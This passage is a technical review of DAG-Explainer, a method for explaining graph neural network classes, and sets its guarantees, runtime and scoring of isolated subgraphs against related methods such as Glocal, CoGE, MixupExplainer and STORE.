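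The vote also favours small sets, because adding a less popular structure lowers the average. This helps explain why the final set for the GCN on MUTAG had only four structures, although each run produced 18.5 on average. Four structures are easier to read, but they may cover fewer molecules.

### What the guarantee is worth

Lv and Chen present a theoretical guarantee as one of their main contributions. Guarantees for greedy algorithms usually rely on submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that adding a structure to a set gains no more than adding it to any of its subsets. S has this property because a larger set leaves fewer new graphs to cover, but F lacks it because F is an average. Adding e4 to {e1} lowers F from 1 to 0.8, but adding it to {e1, e3} lowers F only to 0.87.

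Santiago and Yoshida (2020), in *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio*, analysed RandomGreedy for functions that have the property only approximately. They call such functions weakly submodular. Let Δ(Y) be the gain from adding a whole group Y to an existing set, and Δ(y) the gain from adding just one member y of the group. Whenever the set and the group share no members, the single gains must satisfy

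$$\sum_{y \in Y} \Delta(y) \ge \begin{cases} \gamma\,\Delta(Y) & \text{if } \Delta(Y) \ge 0 \\ \Delta(Y)/\gamma & \text{if } \Delta(Y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Submodular functions satisfy this with γ = 1, and a smaller γ allows larger departures. The expected result of RandomGreedy is then at least

$$\gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma k}\right)^{k-1}$$

times the best possible value, which approaches $\gamma e^{-1/\gamma}$ as k grows.

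Lv and Chen prove that J satisfies the condition with γ = 1/|C|. For ten candidates, the limit is 0.0000045, so the guarantee is next to nothing. Santiago and Yoshida themselves describe a single γ as very pessimistic, because it has to hold for every pair of sets, and they prove a second theorem that allows different values at different steps. Lv and Chen apply this theorem to J, using the fact that only F breaks submodularity, and obtain

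$$\left(1 - \frac{|C|+1}{2k}\right)^{k-1} \quad \text{for } k \ge \left\lceil \frac{|C|+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

This bound improves on the earlier one. For ten candidates, it approaches 0.4% as k grows, about 900 times the earlier limit. But the experiments use the smallest k that the theorem allows, where the bound is weakest. If |C| is odd and greater than 1, k is exactly (|C| + 1)/2, so the expression in brackets and the bound are both 0. If |C| is even, the bound is $(|C| + 2)^{-|C|/2}$, which is 1/36 for four candidates and about 0.000004 for ten.

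Choosing any single candidate already does better than this. In a two-class problem, every candidate has a class score above 0.5, and D and Z are each at least 1 − 1/|C| when only one structure is chosen. With equal weights and 1,000 candidates, J is then at least 2.498. Since J can never exceed 4, any candidate, however poor, reaches at least 62% of the best possible value. Even a strong guarantee for J would therefore be weak evidence that the chosen structures explain the class well.

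Other formulations of the problem allow stronger guarantees. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that reads the nodes in a single pass and always reaches at least a quarter of the best possible value of its own objective.

The better evidence for DAG-Explainer is an experiment on Is_Acyclic in which Lv and Chen also searched every possible set of candidates, for structures of each size separately and for all sizes together. The final set from the vote was identical to the best set in every case. Many of these searches had ten candidates or fewer, so the agreement doesn't show how the method performs with hundreds.

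The agreement also depends on the vote. For the GCN's acyclic class, the final structure is the star, with a self-support of 0.826, but the individual runs averaged only 0.582, so a single run is a poor substitute for the full procedure.

### Comparison with Glocal

The main competitor is Glocal, which Lv and Chen had developed with Caleb Chen Cao in *On Glocal Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Glocal also mines the data for structures, looking for ones that are faithful to the classifier and general within the class. It narrows the search by checking how the classifier's output changes when it masks a structure in the original graphs.

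The table compares the final sets. Each number is an average over the structures in the set.

| Class | Network | Class score, Glocal | Class score, DAG-Explainer | Self-support, Glocal | Self-support, DAG-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | GCN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cyclic | GIN | 0.746 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Acyclic | GCN | 0.521 | 0.957 | 0.467 | 0.826 |
| Acyclic | GIN | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.826 |
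| Mutagenic | GCN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 |
| Mutagenic | GIN | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary epidemic | GINE | 0.584 | 0.918 | 0.537 | 0.804 |
| High-risk epidemic | GINE | 0.901 | 0.979 | 0.524 | 0.800 |

The tie in self-support for the cyclic class means little, because any structure with a ring occurs only in cyclic graphs. However, DAG-Explainer found a ring for the GCN and a ladder for the GIN, while Glocal found only rings. For the acyclic class, Glocal mostly found paths, which occur in nearly every graph.

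The gap is widest on MUTAG. DAG-Explainer found four structures for the GCN and two for the GIN, none of which occurs in a non-mutagenic molecule. The GIN's two structures resemble two of the GCN's but are smaller, which Lv and Chen take as a sign that the networks classify molecules in partly similar ways. Their example of a good explanation is O–C–O, two oxygens joined by a carbon, which scores 1.0 and occurs only in mutagenic molecules. Some of the perfect self-support may still be due to chance.

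Restricting the search to the data did not lower the class score on MUTAG, where DAG-Explainer's and XGNN's structures both score 1.0. DAG-Explainer's structures also have slightly fewer bonds. For the GCN, they average 5.0 compared with XGNN's 5.9, and for the GIN, 4.5 compared with 5.4.

On Highschool, the structures behind the averages differ widely. The four for the ordinary epidemic have self-supports of 0.63, 0.67, 0.92 and 1.00. They make sense, because none shows the disease spreading from one student to another. In the two structures for the high-risk epidemic, every risky contact led to an infection.

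Part of Glocal's disadvantage comes from the choice of measure. Glocal rewards structures that are common in the class, including those found in every molecule, while DAG-Explainer's weights were chosen by searching for low denial on the same graphs used in the comparison. The comparison shows that a method can reduce denial sharply without losing class score, but it is weaker evidence of which method would do better on new graphs.

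### Running time

Lv and Chen report the time for a single run of DAG-Explainer, but the final set needs 1,000 runs. The table gives their times multiplied by 1,000 and summed over all networks and classes for each dataset.

| Dataset | Mining | 1,000 runs | DAG-Explainer in total | Glocal in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is_Acyclic | 3,290 s | 36 s | 55 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| MUTAG | 7 s | 225 s | 4 minutes | 12 seconds |
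| Highschool | 537 s | 46,377 s | 13 hours | 11 minutes |

DAG-Explainer is faster on Is_Acyclic because it mines the structures once, while Glocal starts again for each network. Lv and Chen suggest using this advantage to compare many network designs on one dataset. On Highschool, by contrast, a single run takes about 23 seconds, and repeated runs account for most of the total time. The runs are independent, so they could run in parallel on several processors.

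Lv and Chen also write that DAG-Explainer is faster than XGNN on MUTAG even with mining included. That is true of a single run. For the GCN, XGNN took about 17 seconds per graph, or roughly 174 seconds for all ten, while DAG-Explainer's full procedure, with mining and 1,000 runs, took 221 seconds. For the GIN, XGNN took about 107 seconds to generate seven graphs, and DAG-Explainer took 18 seconds.

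Exhaustive search is the better choice when there are few candidates. With seven-node structures for the acyclic class, it took 2.1 seconds for the GIN and 3.2 for the GCN, while a thousand runs of the random algorithm would take 4.7 and 4.2 seconds. Exhaustive search is also certain to find the best set.

### What mining cannot find

The limit of seven nodes rules out the best-known structure in this literature, a carbon ring with an NO2 group, which has nine atoms. DAG-Explainer can find the ring or the group, but not both together. Raising the limit makes mining much slower. On Is_Acyclic, mining took 17 seconds for five-node structures, 134 for six and 802 for seven. If the time kept growing sixfold with each added node, nine-node structures would take about eight hours.

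The frequency threshold rules out rare structures. On the larger collection of 4,337 molecules, a threshold of 1% would require a structure to occur in at least 44 molecules. A group found in 40 molecules, all of them mutagenic, would be strong evidence about the classifier, but DAG-Explainer would exclude it. Lowering the threshold lets in more accidental patterns and lengthens the list of candidates, and a longer list weakens the penalty for denial.

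By design, DAG-Explainer only chooses structures that occur in the data, so it can't show whether the classifier recognises an absent structure, such as five fully connected nodes, as a cyclic graph. It also treats its structures as separate explanations, so it can't show that a class requires two of them together.

DAG-Explainer shares some of these limits with much older work on classifying graphs. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) describes a common strategy of mining all frequent structures and then keeping those that best separate the classes. According to *DS-Span*, this two-phase approach wastes effort because class labels don't influence which structures the program grows. Its method scores structures during the search by how well they separate the classes. A similar change to DAG-Explainer could reduce the computation needed to look for larger or rarer structures. But the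 search would then depend on the classifier's predictions, so every new network would need a separate search.

### Later methods for explaining a class

LogicXGNN, by Geng and colleagues, takes its structures from the data without listing every small subgraph. For each node, it considers only the part of the graph that can affect the node's final vector, which is everything within L edges for a network with L layers. The number of these neighbourhoods can't exceed the number of nodes in the dataset, so the list stays manageable even for large datasets. On 203,088 graphs of Reddit discussions, LogicXGNN took a little over an hour, and its rules agreed with the classifier 87.4% of the time. However, the network's depth fixes the size of the structures, so a small group of atoms usually appears together with its surroundings.

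Geng and colleagues also measured how consistent the explanations were when they repeated the whole process, including training the network. On Mutagenicity, this stability was 67% for LogicXGNN and 37.5% for GraphTrail. Lv and Chen do not report stability for DAG-Explainer, although a second set of 1,000 runs could in principle select different structures.

Other researchers build the explanation into the classifier. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe et al., 2026) groups similar node vectors into concepts during training and derives concepts for subgraphs and whole graphs from them. Its reported accuracy is competitive with that of other models. GraphOracle, the classifier in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma et al., 2025), is closer to DAG-Explainer because it works with subgraphs of the training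 data.

GraphOracle collects these subgraphs by random walks of fixed length that start from the best-connected nodes. It computes a vector z for each graph and each subgraph, then compares them with

$$\psi(G, s) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_G - z_s\|^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

This similarity is 1 if the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The list of similarities, one per subgraph, replaces the graph's own vector as the input to the final layers. After training, the weights of the last layer show how strongly each class depends on each subgraph. An extra term in the training objective encourages each subgraph to clearly indicate one class.

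Liu and colleagues used GraphOracle to re-examine two earlier self-explaining networks, ProtGNN and PGIB. Both learn prototypes, typical patterns for each class, but their creators had tested them only as explanations of single predictions. Liu and colleagues ranked the prototypes, or GraphOracle's subgraphs, by how much their contributions differ between classes. They then measured how far the probability of the correct class fell when they masked the top-ranked ones and, separately, when they kept only those. If the top-ranked patterns determine the predictions, the first drop should be large and the second close to zero.

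The table gives the first drop minus the second, in percentage points, with half of the patterns counted as important. BACE is a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit a human enzyme.

| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.50 | −21.87 | 32.74 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.07 | −10.17 | 20.91 |
| BACE | 4.28 | 3.88 | 26.21 |

On MUTAG, masking PGIB's most important prototypes left the average probability almost unchanged, while keeping only those prototypes lowered it by 21.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PGIB's design, which also gives the final layers a subgraph from the molecule being classified. The predictions depend mostly on that subgraph, so the prototypes reveal little about how PGIB recognises a class.

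GraphOracle's own high numbers are less surprising, since all the information it uses about a graph passes through the similarities that the test masks. Its top subgraph for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG is NO2. Liu and colleagues also count this as a success, treating NO2 as the correct answer, but NO2 hardly separates the classes in this dataset.

GraphOracle also never checks whether a graph contains a subgraph. A molecule can have a vector close to that of a subgraph it lacks, so a large weight cannot replace counts of support and denial. Liu and colleagues do not compare GraphOracle with DAG-Explainer. DAG-Explainer can explain an already trained network, whereas GraphOracle has to replace it. Replacing the network did not lower accuracy on MUTAG, where GraphOracle reached 91% on the test molecules and an ordinary GIN reached 88%. On Mutagenicity, GraphOracle reached only 76%, compared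 with 82% for the GIN.

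## Scoring a subgraph cut out of its graph

DAG-Explainer takes its candidate subgraphs from real graphs but scores each one by giving it to the classifier without the rest of its graph. A five-atom fragment may occur in a hundred training molecules, but the classifier never trained on that fragment as a complete input. The fragment's score shows how the classifier responds to an unfamiliar graph, and the classifier may use the same atoms quite differently inside a molecule.

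### A ring that scores 0.0028

SubgraphX explained the mutagenic class of MUTAG with a ring of six carbons, but the classifier gives the ring alone a mutagenic score of only 0.0028. Lv and Chen take this to mean that the classifier does not recognise the ring as mutagenic. Since there are only two classes, the ring's non-mutagenic score is 0.9972, so on this reading the ring counts strongly against mutagenicity and SubgraphX's explanation is wrong.

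However, the same ring occurs with NO2 attached in 167 of the 188 molecules, 114 of which are mutagenic. The classifier gets nearly all of those 114 right, so the ring does not prevent a mutagenic prediction when the rest of the molecule is present. The lone ring lacks the nitro group that every compound in MUTAG has, and its low score may only show how the network scores a graph with no nitrogen or oxygen.

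SubgraphX rates a subgraph by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory defined as the average amount a part adds when it joins other parts. A ring could add a lot next to a nitro group even if it scores close to zero alone.

The arithmetic of a GCN supports this second reading. Lv and Chen do not name the network behind the 0.0028, but if it was their GCN, the score contains no information about the ring. Every carbon in the lone ring has three neighbours, counting itself, so each of its three incoming messages has weight 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. The messages are identical because all the atoms are carbon, and the weights add up to 1, so each carbon gets the same vector as a single carbon atom with no bonds, in this layer and in every later one. Average pooling leaves that vector unchanged, so a lone carbon atom, a ring of five carbons and a ring of six would all score 0.0028.

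Where two rings are fused, the carbons they share have an extra neighbour. In naphthalene, which consists of two such rings, the weights for a shared carbon add up to 1.08 instead of 1. The network can use this difference to detect fused rings, but cutting out one ring removes the difference.

High scores deserve the same caution. O–C–O, Lv and Chen's example of a good explanation, gets its 1.0 as an input of three atoms.

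### Comparing whole graphs

Faber and colleagues propose that an explainer should use only graphs like those in training, a requirement they call Distribution Compliant Explanation. It would rule out scoring the ring alone. Their example is a network that detects cliques, groups of nodes that are all joined to one another. Occlusion, an explanation method, deletes each edge separately and records how much the prediction changes. The edge with the largest effect was not part of any clique. Deleting it split the graph in two, and the network had trained only on connected graphs. Faber and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, a small change chosen to cause a wrong prediction. A method that looks for the deletion with the largest effect can't distinguish an edge like this from a real explanation.

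Their own method, CoGE, never deletes anything. It explains a graph by comparing it with other whole graphs:

1. It finds the ten most similar graphs in the same class and the ten most similar in the other class.
2. It gives each node of the graph an equal share of a total weight of 1. It then computes the cheapest way to move this weight onto the nodes of each comparison graph, where moving weight between two nodes costs more the further apart their vectors are in the classifier's last layer. The total cost is the optimal transport distance.
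3. It adjusts the shares to bring the graph closer to the other class and further from its own, with a penalty for straying from equal shares.
4. The nodes that lose weight are the explanation.

Suppose the graph is a tree with a clique attached, and the other class consists of trees with cycles. The tree nodes have good matches in both classes, but the clique nodes have none in the other class, so the program can reduce the distance to that class by lowering their weight. This resembles a search for high support and low denial, with similar vectors in place of exact matches.

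Faber and colleagues tested CoGE on CYCLIQ, a set of 2,000 random trees with either cycles or cliques attached. A GCN classified the test graphs with 99% accuracy. If a graph has x edges in its cycles or cliques, the accuracy of an explanation is the fraction of its x highest-ranked edges that belong to those cycles or cliques.

| Method | Cycles | Cliques | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
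| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

On cycles, the three older methods do about as well as guessing. The shape of the graphs probably explains this for occlusion. Deleting an edge disconnects the graph unless the edge is on a cycle, so the most disruptive deletions are nearly always of the wrong edges.

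CoGE runs the original classifier only on inputs like those it was trained on, so the vectors it compares should be reliable. However, it doesn't test whether the prediction depends on the nodes it highlights. CoGE can select a structure that is typical of one class and reflected in the node vectors, even if the last layers of the network ignore it.

### Removing a subgraph or keeping only it

Most researchers do test the prediction, with two fidelity measures. One removes the explanation s from a graph g, and the other keeps only the explanation:

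$$\text{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\big[f_c(g) - f_c(g - s)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\big[f_c(g) - f_c(s)\big]$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for the graph's class c, and N is the number of graphs. If s is what the prediction depends on, removing it should lower the score a lot, and keeping only s should hardly lower it. A good explanation therefore has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋.

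The simple classifier from earlier multiplies the share of nitrogen and oxygen atoms by 4 and converts the result to a score. Nitrobenzene scores 0.79. Removing the nitro group leaves a carbon ring, which scores 0.50, so Fid₊ for the nitro group is 0.29. The group alone scores 0.98, so Fid₋ is 0.79 − 0.98 = −0.19, as if the fragment were more mutagenic than the molecule.

Lv and Chen's faithfulness measure is the last term of Fid₋, the score of s alone, without the comparison to a whole graph. It has the same weakness, and Fid₊ has a similar one, since a molecule with a hole in it is also an unusual input. Neither fidelity measure accounts for the explanation's size, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, using the whole graph as its own explanation gives a perfect result.

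Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* that a subgraph's score can be misleading when the subgraph is given to the network alone. Their synthetic dataset TR3 has 3,000 graphs, each a random tree with a house, cycle or crane motif attached that determines its class. In one graph that the network correctly classified as a house, the house motif alone scored 0.21 for that class, while a different subgraph with less information about the class scored 0.70.

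On average, the networks gave whole TR3 graphs a score of 0.958 for the right class, but gave the correct motifs alone only 0.438, not far above the 0.333 expected from an even guess. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the average fell from 0.982 to 0.408. Wu and colleagues also found that the TR3 network classified all sorts of subgraphs as cycles. When they scored explanations from six methods in this way, all six got about 33%, the same as if the network always predicted "cycle" and the three classes were equally common.

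### Completing the subgraph

Wu and colleagues describe the problem in causal terms. They want to know how the subgraph affects the prediction, but the shift from whole graphs to fragments also affects it. This shift is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither influences the other. It is hard to measure, so they can't correct for it directly. Instead, they use the front-door adjustment, which needs an intermediate step that carries the whole effect and that the confounder doesn't touch. Their intermediate step is a surrogate, a plausible whole graph g* that contains the subgraph s:

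$$P(Y \mid do(s)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(Y \mid g^*, s')\,P(s')$$

The notation do(s) means setting the subgraph to s rather than observing it, and s′ runs over all subgraphs. If the classifier's output depends only on the surrogate it receives, the inner sum is the surrogate's score. The formula then amounts to completing the subgraph in many plausible ways, feeding each result to the classifier, and averaging the scores.

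The surrogates come from an auto-encoder, which compresses a graph into vectors and rebuilds a graph from them. Wu and colleagues trained it against a discriminator, as in GIN-Graph. In one of their examples, the graph represents a negative film review and the explanation contains "weak" and "n't funny". The explanation alone scored 0.385 for the negative class, but using 50 surrogates raised its estimated importance to 0.913.

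Surrogates also gave a much better ranking of the six explanation methods. Wu and colleagues ranked the methods by how well their subgraphs matched the true motifs, and compared this with the rankings from the two kinds of score. On TR3, the rank correlation (1 means complete agreement) was 0.011 for scores of lone subgraphs and 0.943 with surrogates, where only two neighbouring methods had changed places. On the digits, it rose from −0.142 to 0.943.

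The results for single explanations are weaker. For GNNExplainer's explanations of the digits, the correlation between an explanation's score and its quality rose only from −0.11 to 0.17. Averaging scores over thousands of graphs can rank six methods correctly even when each score is a poor measure of its subgraph's quality, but a program like DAG-Explainer has to evaluate subgraphs one by one.

The generator is part of the problem. Surrogates built around the true TR3 motifs scored 0.603 on average, which recovers only about a third of the drop from 0.958 to 0.438. The generator can also add edges only between nodes already in the subgraph. Given a nitro group cut out of its molecule, it can only join the two oxygens and can't rebuild nitrobenzene.

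This method leaves the original classifier unchanged, but the result also depends on the generator. The encoder learns from both the full graph and the subgraph, and its training rewards vectors that separate the classes, so the surrogate could receive some class information that didn't come from the subgraph. Even a perfect generator would reproduce the correlations in the data, so a ring that always appears with chlorine would get credit for the chlorine's effect.

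### Removing only a few edges

Zheng and colleagues avoid generators because an evaluation's result should not depend on how another network was trained. They also rule out retraining the classifier, since it is what is being explained. Instead, they change the graph less. They replace g − s with a copy of g in which each edge of the explanation s is deleted with probability $\alpha_1$. They replace s alone with s plus the other edges of g, each kept with probability $\alpha_2$. In their experiments, $\alpha_1$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.9.

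Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds and the explanation is the two N–O bonds of a nitro group. For the new Fid₊, both bonds remain in 0.9² = 81% of the random copies, one is missing in 18%, and both are missing in 1%. For the new Fid₋, the program deletes about three of the other 28 bonds.

The reasoning rests on a simple model of how networks fail. Zheng and colleagues assume that the classifier gives the best possible answer with probability

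$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where d is the number of edges by which the input differs from typical graphs, and δ describes how sensitive the network is. If δ is 0.5, one missing edge lowers this probability to 0.71, while a difference of 28 edges lowers it to 0.19. Small deletions reveal less about the explanation, but the answers are more trustworthy.

The new measures were tested by damaging the true motif in each graph step by step, removing some of its edges and adding others from the rest of the graph. As the damage increases, Fid₊ should fall steadily and Fid₋ should rise steadily, so their ideal correlations with the damage are −1 and 1. For a GCN on MUTAG, the old measures had correlations of −0.190 and −0.276, so Fid₋ moved in the wrong direction. The new measures reached −1.000 and 1.000. How badly the old measures fail depends on the network, since with a GIN on MUTAG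 they did well, at −1.000 and 0.886.

The new measures failed the test completely in one case, a GIN trained to classify single nodes in Tree-Grid, a tree with small grids attached. Both correlations were close to perfect but had the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the measures may have been right, because the test, like nearly all comparisons in this literature, assumes that the network relies on the planted motif. If the network relies on something else, a faithful measure should disagree with the motif.

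Of these repairs, this one stays closest to the original classifier, which receives slightly altered real graphs. However, it measures only how sensitive a prediction is to small deletions. In a molecule with two nitro groups, breaking one N–O bond may leave the prediction unchanged because the other group is intact. Even a single deletion can split a molecule in two, so Faber and colleagues' objection still applies to some of the random copies.

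### Borrowing the rest of the graph

*MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) gives the explanation a background taken from another graph. It marks the important edges in graph A and in a randomly chosen graph B, removes the marked part of B, and attaches the rest to the marked part of A with a few random edges. The classifier then scores the mixture, and the search for an explanation uses this score instead of the score of the lone subgraph.

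The mixtures are closer to real graphs than explanations alone are. On the 4,337-molecule version of MUTAG, the classifier's vectors for a whole graph and for its true explanation had an average cosine similarity of 0.775. Replacing the explanation with a mixture raised the average to 0.852. On BA-2motifs, a set of random networks with either a house-shaped motif or a five-node cycle attached, it rose from 0.579 to 0.901.

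The explanations also improved. Zhang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random edge in the true motif gets a higher weight than a random edge outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. PGExplainer, which trains a network to predict each edge's importance, improved from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs, but only from 0.843 to 0.871 on MUTAG.

The proof that the mixtures match the data assumes that a graph's explanation and its background are independent. This is roughly true of BA-2motifs, which was made by attaching motifs to random networks. Molecules are different because chemistry limits which groups can be adjacent. A random connecting edge could join an oxygen of a nitro group to a chlorine atom, which violates valency however similar the vectors are. The method also has to remove the right part of B. If it leaves B's nitro group in the mixture, the score no longer shows what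 A's explanation contributes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drop the independence assumption in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, ProxyExplainer, keeps the same graph's background but alters it slightly. One auto-encoder rebuilds the explanation, and another produces a random variation of the rest of the graph. The two parts are combined into a proxy graph, which the classifier scores.

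They also measured how far true explanations are from whole graphs, using the same three statistics as the D4Explainer paper. For MUTAG, the total distance was 1.032 for the true explanations and 0.317 for the proxy graphs. PGExplainer's explanations were closer to the data than the true ones, with a distance of 0.813. A method that simply prefers subgraphs close to the data could therefore move away from the true explanation.

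On MUTAG, ProxyExplainer had an AUC of 0.977, against 0.863 for MixupExplainer and 0.832 for PGExplainer. But on Zheng and colleagues' revised Fid₊, the three methods scored 0.040, 0.037 and 0.034, and their Fid₋ values were 0.145, 0.146 and 0.148. ProxyExplainer was much better at finding the expected chemical groups, but the classifier's output depended almost equally on the edges each method selected.

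Both methods leave the classifier unchanged but have it score the explanation together with other material. This is a particular concern for ProxyExplainer, because an explanation that misses the nitro group leaves it in the background, and a lightly altered background may be enough to preserve the prediction. A high score for the proxy graph is then weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

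### Training a substitute for the classifier

The classifier can receive unfamiliar inputs during the search for an explanation, before the result is evaluated. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer adjust edge weights that scale the messages passed along each edge, but the classifier was trained on graphs in which every edge had full weight. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how partial weights affect classifiers by separately varying two weights, one for all edges of the true explanation and one for all other edges.

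On BA-2motifs, accuracy was high only when the motif edges and the other edges both had weights close to 1. It fell sharply as the weights of the other edges approached 0, leaving only the motif. In one example, the network classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.3, even though a good explanation would have weights like these partway through the search.

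On MUTAG, the classifier stayed accurate even when the explanation edges had low weights and the background edges had high ones, so it could do without most of the signal from the chemical groups that researchers treat as the right answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that it exploits accidental patterns in the background. If so, an explainer that scores well for highlighting those groups is describing the chemistry rather than what this classifier relies on.

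Their method, STORE, trains a substitute network that can handle weighted edges:

1. An explainer marks the most important 90% of the edges in each training graph.
2. The program makes copies of the graphs in which marked edges get random weights around a high value and the others get weights around a lower one.
3. It trains the substitute on the original graphs and the weighted copies.
4. It trains the explainer again on the substitute and repeats the process with 70% and then 50% of the edges.

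Earlier studies usually trained one classifier and ran the explainers on it several times, but Chen and colleagues trained ten from different random starting points. The table compares AUCs on MUTAG from the ProxyExplainer paper, which appears to have used the same classifier in every run, with those from the STORE paper.

| Explainer | One classifier, 2024 | Ten classifiers, 2026 | Ten classifiers with STORE |
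|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.682 | 0.707 | 0.720 |
| PGExplainer | 0.832 | 0.533 | 0.774 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.863 | 0.799 | 0.783 |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.977 | 0.614 | 0.615 |

ProxyExplainer no longer leads in the 2026 test, where its results vary widely (standard deviation 0.232). The two studies may differ in other settings, but the 0.977 result does not hold for MUTAG classifiers in general. STORE greatly helps PGExplainer but makes almost no difference to ProxyExplainer.

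STORE explains a substitute for the original classifier. The two agreed on 93.5% of test graphs in BA-2motifs, 80.3% in MUTAG and 82.8% in a third dataset, also of molecules. Two unrelated networks with the same accuracies would agree on 87.0%, 65.5% and 62.6%, so the substitute does resemble the original, but it disagrees with it on about one MUTAG molecule in five. The substitute is trained on the true labels rather than the original's predictions, so nothing in its training makes it repeat the original's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained. It is also trained on graphs that emphasise edges an explainer has already picked, so some of its reliance on those edges comes from the method.

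Chen and colleagues prove that the two networks have the same explanations if three conditions hold: each graph has only one valid explanation, adding structure to a graph never changes that explanation, and both networks are close to the lowest possible error. A molecule with two nitro groups casts doubt on the first condition. The third is doubtful even for BA-2motifs. The motif determines the class in that dataset, so the lowest possible error should be close to zero, but both networks get about 7% of the test graphs wrong.

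### Training new classifiers on the explanations

A proposal from February 2026 moves further from the original classifier. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that fidelity can't tell a real cause from a coincidence, because a classifier may rely on either. A real cause should keep working when the data change. They therefore train a new network with guidance from an explainer and test it on graphs of a different kind. The Explanation-Generalization Score compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary network:

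$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If the ordinary network gets 60% of the new graphs right and the guided one gets 66%, the score is 10%. The guidance is a training penalty that grows when the prediction is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation, so the guided network learns to ignore those nodes.

Zhang and colleagues sort the molecular data by a property such as molecular weight and divide them into four parts. They train a network on one part, such as the lightest molecules, and test it on the other three. The full study covers two synthetic and two molecular datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers, for a total of 11,200 combinations. The test graphs are also out of distribution, but they are complete molecules, so the problem of scoring fragments doesn't arise.

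The Explanation-Generalization Score does not measure the original classifier and isn't meant to. If a classifier relies on accidental background patterns, as the MUTAG networks in the STORE experiments may, a faithful explanation would highlight the background. A network guided by that explanation would do badly on new molecules, so the explanation would get a low score. An explainer could get a high score by ignoring the classifier and marking the true cause. This suits a chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules mutagenic, but it could hide the classifier's reliance on background patterns from someone checking it for faults.

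### What this means for DAG-Explainer

The F term in DAG-Explainer's objective is the average score the classifier gives the chosen structures when each is fed in alone. Taking the structures from the data lets the program count support and denial, but it does not make these scores more reliable. The house motif scored 0.21 even though it occurred in every house graph of TR3.

Misleadingly high and misleadingly low scores have different consequences. The other terms can offset a score that is too high. For example, the carbon ring with NO2 scores 0.99998 on its own, but only 68.3% of the molecules that contain it are mutagenic. Denial depends on the classifier's predictions for whole molecules, so it can correct for this if its weight in the objective is large enough.

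DAG-Explainer has no step that corrects a misleadingly low score. Before it counts anything, it scores each structure on its own and assigns it to the class with the highest score. With three classes, a score of 0.21 can't be the highest, so the house would become a candidate for the cycle or crane class. Graphs in those classes aren't designed to contain houses, so the house's support there would be close to zero and the program would be unlikely to select it. The results would then omit the structure that defines the house class, with no sign that it was missing.

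Alternatively, one could average the classifier's scores over all the graphs in the dataset that contain the structure. Chen and colleagues use a similar idea in the STORE paper, where an explanation is sufficient if the predictions for graphs that contain it match the prediction for the graph it came from. Averaging needs no generator or new network, and DAG-Explainer already has the necessary information. But the average would be nearly the same as self-support, with scores in place of yes-or-no predictions. It would repeat what support and denial already measure, and it could not separate a structure from others that always appear alongside it.

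Scoring the structure alone at least tests the classifier on the structure itself. A better replacement would test the structure inside real graphs, with changes as small as those of Zheng and colleagues. For O–C–O, the program could delete one carbon–oxygen bond at a time in the molecules that contain the structure, record how far the mutagenic score falls, and compare that drop with the effect of deleting other bonds in the same molecules.

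## Whether trust requires explanations found in the data

DAG-Explainer considers only structures that occur in the dataset, and Lv and Chen defend this restriction mainly by appealing to trust. They write that an explanation without data-awareness is "not trustworthy or convincing". They also predict that people who see a doubtful structure will reject the classifier "even if its performance is decent". They don't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

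1. People judge a classifier by whether its explanations fit what they know about the domain.
2. The graphs that the classifier receives in use will resemble the dataset.
3. A structure that occurs in none of these graphs played no part in the classifier's decisions about them.
4. Therefore, an explanation that shows such a structure should not earn trust.

Lv and Chen's argument depends on the assumption that future graphs will contain only structures found in the dataset, but they never state it.

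It is also unclear whether trust here means trust in the explanation or in the classifier. A chemist who sees an oxygen with six bonds in an XGNN explanation has good reason to ignore that structure as a guide to mutagenicity. But the classifier gives it a score of 1.0, which is also some reason to doubt the classifier. An explainer that shows only plausible structures would prevent this doubt without improving the classifier.

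### Fit with the domain

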